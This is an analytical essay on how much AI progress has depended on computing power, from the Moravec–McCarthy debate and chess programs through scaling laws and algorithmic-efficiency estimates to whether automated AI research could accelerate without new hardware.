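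McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) called it "simply false" that AI's past progress had waited for faster machines. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to run the program slowly and show that it could see. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

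McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could do it if somebody knew how to program them, and he still thought so decades later in *What is artificial intelligence?*. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase, so the two seem to have disagreed less than Moravec's recollections suggest.

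Moravec's best answer was an analogy with flight. An aircraft with a weak engine has to be almost perfect to get off the ground, but a powerful engine will make even a roof shingle fly, and engineers can then work out the aerodynamics by experiment. Likewise, a program that takes two days per image can be run, but it is very hard to develop because programmers have to test many versions on many images.

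A later success in mathematics shows how both men could be right. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine could have found the same proof in under five years. The computers of the 1970s were fast enough in McCarthy's sense, but nobody could have perfected the program by trial and error at five years per attempt.

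They also had different parts of AI in mind. As Moravec explains, reasoning programs of the 1970s performed at a modest human level, so their developers could reasonably think the hardware was adequate. In computer vision, a single image filled the computer's memory and took hours to analyse. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec calls the idea that hardware was sufficient plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing". In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he also wrote that he suspected researchers had kept quiet about their weak computers for fear of losing funding.

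### Typical machines and chosen fields

Moravec's figure of 1 MIPS describes a typical AI computer rather than the fastest one, so Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer. Giving all of the field's equipment to 1 per cent of its sites would have made each of them 100 times as powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that each of those sites would still have ten times as much computing power as before, so by Moravec's logic AI would still have advanced faster.

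Moravec's model doesn't settle whether AI's past progress waited for faster machines, because it assumes that hardware sets the date of human-level AI. In the model, trading researchers for computers moves that date from year 20 to as early as year 14. Moravec was confident that trial and error would work because evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, but that limit is much too loose to show how many researchers are enough.

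AlexNet allows a rough check on Hanson's question. Its training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken a 1-MIPS machine about 15,000 years and a 500-MIPS desktop of 1998 about 30 years. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could have done it in less than two weeks, even at 31 per cent of its peak speed, the fraction that AlexNet's graphics cards achieved. Slow hardware therefore kept this kind of AI out of reach for typical researchers, but not for a team with access to that supercomputer. Such a team would still have lacked AlexNet's collection of labelled photographs, which appeared only in 2009.

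Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to need so much processing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. It would be no surprise if progress in the avoided fields followed hardware, since researchers had already identified them as limited by it.

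Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most intelligence was unconscious and required trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help collect that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the data gathering.

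Duch made a similar objection, calling speed "just one necessary condition" and arguing that AI also needed ways to represent complex knowledge, time and space, as well as common sense and perhaps a body. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, and AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that computing power was necessary, which Duch had already accepted, but it doesn't show that computing power was enough.

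Language models have since turned much of the knowledge problem into a computing problem. Starting in 1984, people on the Cyc project entered common-sense facts by hand, but Cyc never matched the range of knowledge that language models later learned from text. Hanson was right that faster machines could not supply this knowledge by themselves, because the models needed the trillions of words people had put online. But once that text existed, computing power largely determined how much a model could learn from it.

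### What it took to play chess

Chess is Moravec's best evidence because chess programmers kept getting faster machines when other AI researchers did not. Companies such as IBM, Cray and AT&T lent them their best computers for the publicity. The top program's rating rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS because it examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one.

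He gave some credit to a few good ideas, but more to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. That is about 23 doublings, so if it explained the whole improvement, each doubling added about 80 rating points. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) puts the share due to hardware at only about half, though her estimates for chess are very noisy.

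Later programs needed far less computing power. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,900. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. The phone's processor ran at 528 megahertz, so it was probably about as powerful as a 500-MIPS desktop from 1998.

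The phone's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so it might not have beaten him. Still, desktop computers could probably have played chess at close to world-championship level in 1998 if someone had written the program. This also weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his estimate for the brain, because Deep Blue's method needed three million MIPS and a better method could work with thousands of times less.

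### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turns Moravec's view of history into advice about which methods to study. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a more general method overtakes these programs. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

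Chess is one of Sutton's examples, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because the computing power they can use hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve.

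Sutton's argument still leaves a large role for ideas, since somebody had to invent the statistical methods. He acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in notions, such as convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that such designs are human knowledge, and that people also have to choose what a network learns from. Sutton's examples are all famous successes, so judging how reliable the lesson is would also require counting the general methods that failed despite plenty of computation.

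### Scaling laws

Sutton's claim became much more precise for language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *L*, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more text.

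DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ operations. With ten times as much computation, divided equally between a larger model and more data, the loss would fall only to about 1.86.

Choosing the right model size also saved a lot of computing. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took nearly as much computation as training Chinchilla, and its predicted loss is 1.99. A model with Gopher's proportions would have needed about four times Gopher's computation to match Chinchilla. Epoch AI could not reproduce the original fit when it reanalysed the data in 2024, and with its constants the factor is a little over two.

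Scaling laws are the clearest evidence that more computing improves AI when the method stays the same, but they apply only to methods that already work. Nobody has a similar formula for the logic programs of the 1970s. There is no reason to think those programs would have learned to write essays on a faster machine, which was McCarthy's point about the billionfold increase.

### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

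In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that forecasters can't use the brain's computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing is available, how quickly knowledge of AI grows, and how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. The computing required must fall as knowledge grows, so computers will eventually be fast enough, but nobody can work out when.

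Suppose computers are a million times too slow, so their speed must double about 20 times. If it doubles every 18 months and the amount of computation required never changes, they will be fast enough in 30 years. If better programs also halve the computation required every 18 months, it will take 15 years.

Yudkowsky notes that nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw about 20 watts, as the brain does, because machines use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. A processor can do a billion steps in sequence each second, while a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times. Fast sequential steps can imitate slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible, so a good program might need fewer operations than a brain.

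The comparison of computing power to energy is too strong, because AI researchers often had to wait for more computing power but never for 20 watts of electricity. Yudkowsky also says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but *Mind Children* gave that date only for a supercomputer with enough processing power.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He treats the brain comparison as a soft upper limit on when advanced AI will arrive, because by the time a company can afford to build it by brute force, either the company will do so or someone will have found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky had already objected that this argument assumes brute force would work. He suspected that making GPT-3 much larger would stop improving it at about the level of a GPT-4, which did not yet exist.

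Karnofsky has been right about brute force so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that no new kind of AI has replaced the approach Cotra had in mind. The largest change since 2020 was probably in 2024, when models arrived that do more computation while answering a question. But Yudkowsky was right to distrust Cotra's date. Her report gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the same blog, and most current forecasts are earlier.

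Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly programs improve, which is one of the things Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain. Including the growth in computing, she expected an overall improvement of 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. If these rates stayed constant, a trillionfold improvement would take about 22 years at hers and 12 at the actual one.

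### Measuring better programs

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a new program needs to match an old one. Grace examined six fields, including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed about 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. The latest matched AlexNet's accuracy with about 1/44 of the computation.

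Anson Ho and other researchers studied more than 200 results from language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. But they found that more computation had contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms had.

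| Estimate | Task | Period | Computation halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, as summarised by Christiano | Six fields | Up to 2013 | 13 to 36 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Predicting text | 2012 to 2023 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, as quoted in 2026 | Leading AI models | 2020 to 2025 | 7 to 8 months |

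The three rates for neural networks are faster than the improvement in computing per dollar, which has doubled about every two years. If training compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year, compute accounts for about 54 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of that share came from higher spending. At Epoch AI's rates of one doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, cheaper chips alone account for only 12 to 17 per cent of the combined growth.

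Algorithms and hardware are hard to separate this neatly, though. Earlier estimates implied that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and drew on other published results, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs grew as the researchers used more computation.

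This finding supports Moravec in a way he didn't anticipate. A researcher with a 1-MIPS computer could have had an excellent idea, tested it on a tiny network and seen almost no benefit. Weak hardware may therefore have held back AI partly by making good ideas look ordinary. The finding also means some of the measured progress in algorithms would not have happened without faster computers.

### Was there a hardware overhang, and is there one now?

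A hardware overhang exists if computers are already far more powerful than the best possible software would need. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* emphasises that, in that case, owners could switch large amounts of hardware to running powerful AI as soon as somebody wrote the software. Progress might then be very sudden.

The simplest way to find a past overhang is to ask whether a later program could have run on an earlier computer. LessWrong's *computing overhang* mentions a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped up the solution about 1,000-fold, and better algorithms about 43,000-fold. With the algorithms of 2003, a 1988 computer could have solved the problem in about 17 hours. This task clearly had an overhang, and the phone's success suggests that chess did too.

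The answer for image recognition is different for running a network and training it. Once trained, AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture, so a 500-MIPS desktop with enough memory could have done it in about three seconds. Training it would have required a supercomputer, as calculated above.

Language models are much less suited to the hardware of the 1990s. In 2024 a start-up called EXO Labs ran some on a Windows 98 computer with a 350-megahertz processor. A toy model with 260,000 weights produced more than 35 tokens a second, but one with a billion weights took over a minute for each token. These results don't rule out an overhang, because a far more efficient program might still exist, and finding it would prove that the overhang was there.

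Today's AI companies have a weaker kind of overhang, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. Training uses about six operations per weight per token and running uses about two, so in the time a cluster takes to train a model, it could run the model on about three times as many tokens as the training data contained. Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken its 16,000 GPUs about 70 days. The same GPUs could in principle have then run about 150,000 copies at once for another 70 days, each producing 50 tokens a second.

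Human-level software could have even more hardware available. If it needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest known data centres could run about 16 million copies. Most of those chips are already in use, as the shortages of 2026 showed, but their owners would presumably reassign them if they could make more money by running the new software.

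A new method that matched the leading models with, say, a thousandth of their training compute would be strong evidence of an overhang in the full sense. Steady progress will eventually have a similar effect. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in five years training a model as good as today's will take about 1/240 as much computation. However, the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a laboratory that can afford only small models should expect much slower gains.

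## Can AI research speed up if hardware does not?

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding better algorithms, and companies can hire researchers only so fast. If AI systems learn to do most of this work, a laboratory could multiply its research labour within months while its stock of chips hardly changed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress might then accelerate without new hardware. Better algorithms would make the AI systems more capable and cheaper to run, and these systems would find still better algorithms.

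Diminishing returns could stop AI from continually speeding up AI research, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what AI can contribute to the next round. A fixed stock of chips might also cap progress, no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory ran, because researchers usually have to train models to test an idea.

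### Can thinking replace chips?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use *σ* per cent more computing per worker. When computing *K* and research labour *L* have equal weights, research output is

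(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Suppose labour and computing both start at 1, so that output is also 1. Labour then rises to 1,000 while computing stays fixed. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If *σ* is 2, *ρ* is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

| Elasticity | Gain from 1,000 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
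|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | No limit |

Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input limits output. Tom Davidson discusses this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), quoting Epoch AI, which pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

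### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The elasticity is above 1 if computing per employee rose by a larger proportion than the price of labour relative to computing.

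Their main estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for computing. But they also tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Although computing got cheaper, training runs grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which is what we would expect if people can't replace large experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

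Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing. One alternative method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though its margin of error includes 1.

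Better data on laboratories' spending suggest that experiments use far more computing than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
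| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is smaller than their share of spending. For OpenAI, the figures imply a ratio of research to final training of about nine to one, while Whitfill and Wu used one to three. A different ratio wouldn't change their estimates if it had stayed constant since 2014, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio did.

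A laboratory could also free only a limited number of chips for experiments by cutting other uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models for customers. By these figures, if OpenAI had cancelled every final training run and stopped serving customers, it could have increased the rest of its research computing by only about half.

### Can smaller experiments do the job?

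Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI might increase research labour a thousandfold or more. Their estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because companies reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson suggests fast AI researchers could do so in days or weeks.

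He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and use small models to predict how an idea would work in a large one. They might also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as writing better software around existing models.

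A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them, because the largest models become more capable too. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving even though training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so that the world can now run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago.

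This answer is weaker than it seems, because laboratories hired many more researchers and bought many more chips over the same period. Progress on algorithms might have slowed if they hadn't. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale is a more direct problem for Davidson, because an AI researcher limited to small models might have discarded the transformer as a minor improvement.

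Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill raise a further objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that applies even if computing sets no absolute ceiling. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and computing has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling labour alone increases research effort by only 26 per cent. On their figures, this cuts the returns to automated research to about a third, too low for progress to keep accelerating. They propose settling the question with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

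Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour would then speed up research 10- to 32-fold, and the ceiling would matter much more later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year and without more hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative.

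### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid estimating the elasticity of substitution. They ask instead how much a better AI model helps researchers build the next one. In their model, progress keeps accelerating with fixed hardware and staff if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort;
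- how much research effort grows when AI models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past models suggest that the third number is about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

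Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was still close to zero. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent would make people about four times as productive, which is the effect Anthropic's staff have since reported from using Claude. Gains of 15 per cent would have made them more than nine times as productive.

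The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own productivity. Engineering is also only one part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers would speed up research as a whole by less.

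The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only triple, the first number rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

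In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI also found that the rate of algorithmic progress matters most. Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest.

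For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to produce more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that it produces 3.45 doublings of capability, which he uses to measure the limit that human-only tasks place on research, and 1.07 doublings of efficiency. In simulations that varied the inputs within their likely ranges, progress kept accelerating 49 per cent of the time. That share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest.

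His model covers the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for training and experiments. Including them would probably lower the 49 per cent figure.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training has two essential stages that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total computing falls to 55 per cent of what it was, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even if that stage needed no computing, the improvement would be only twofold until AI could improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that it can check with few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and least with work such as designing new kinds of network, where checking an idea takes many more.

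### What laboratories report

Most of the 2026 measurements of automated AI research come from AI companies. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level 4 on an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

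If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. But Anthropic has reported in a system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model, that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

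Some of the delay comes from code review rather than chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it. Choosing what to research may be less of an obstacle than it was. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

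OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

The median researcher at OpenAI spent about $600 a day on coding agents in late August, up from almost nothing in February, according to a company chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 in 250 working days. The spending shows that OpenAI considers the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure the discoveries that result.

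Companies' demand for chips is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026. Anthropic has also been looking for more computing, which Epoch AI attributes to rapidly growing demand for Anthropic's models. If customers use most of the new chips, the shortage is weak evidence about whether experiments are holding back research.

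### When AI improves the chips

AI could also speed up research by improving hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops that are slower than the one in software. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots help manufacture more of them.

The design loop has already started on a small scale. Google has used AI since about 2020 to arrange the components on some of its TPUs, though other researchers have disputed how much this improves on existing methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also reduced the training time of one of Google's language models by 1 per cent.

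A company can copy a better algorithm to all its chips almost immediately, but a better chip design affects only the chips made after it. Even Google's unusually quick first TPU took 15 months. Suppose a chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture, test and install. An AI that did the design work instantly would halve the wait, but making that AI smarter would not shorten the wait further. Engineers also need to test finished chips to find faults that simulations miss.

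Improving chip manufacturing takes even longer. Neither TSMC's A14 process, announced in 2025, nor its latest 3 nm factory will be in volume production before 2028. AI might find a better recipe for etching silicon or detect defects sooner in an existing factory. But TSMC would need new buildings and lithography machines to increase output many times over, and ASML and its suppliers would have to expand before they could deliver those machines. Robots might eventually speed up this construction, but building the robots would also take time.

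Laboratories can get more chips without waiting for either loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more hardware of the existing kind. Leading laboratories could also take over chips from other users, who still have most of them, according to Epoch AI. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or about 3.3-fold a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in research labour over a year would double output if a laboratory's hardware stayed fixed, but would raise it about 6.5-fold if its hardware grew at that rate.
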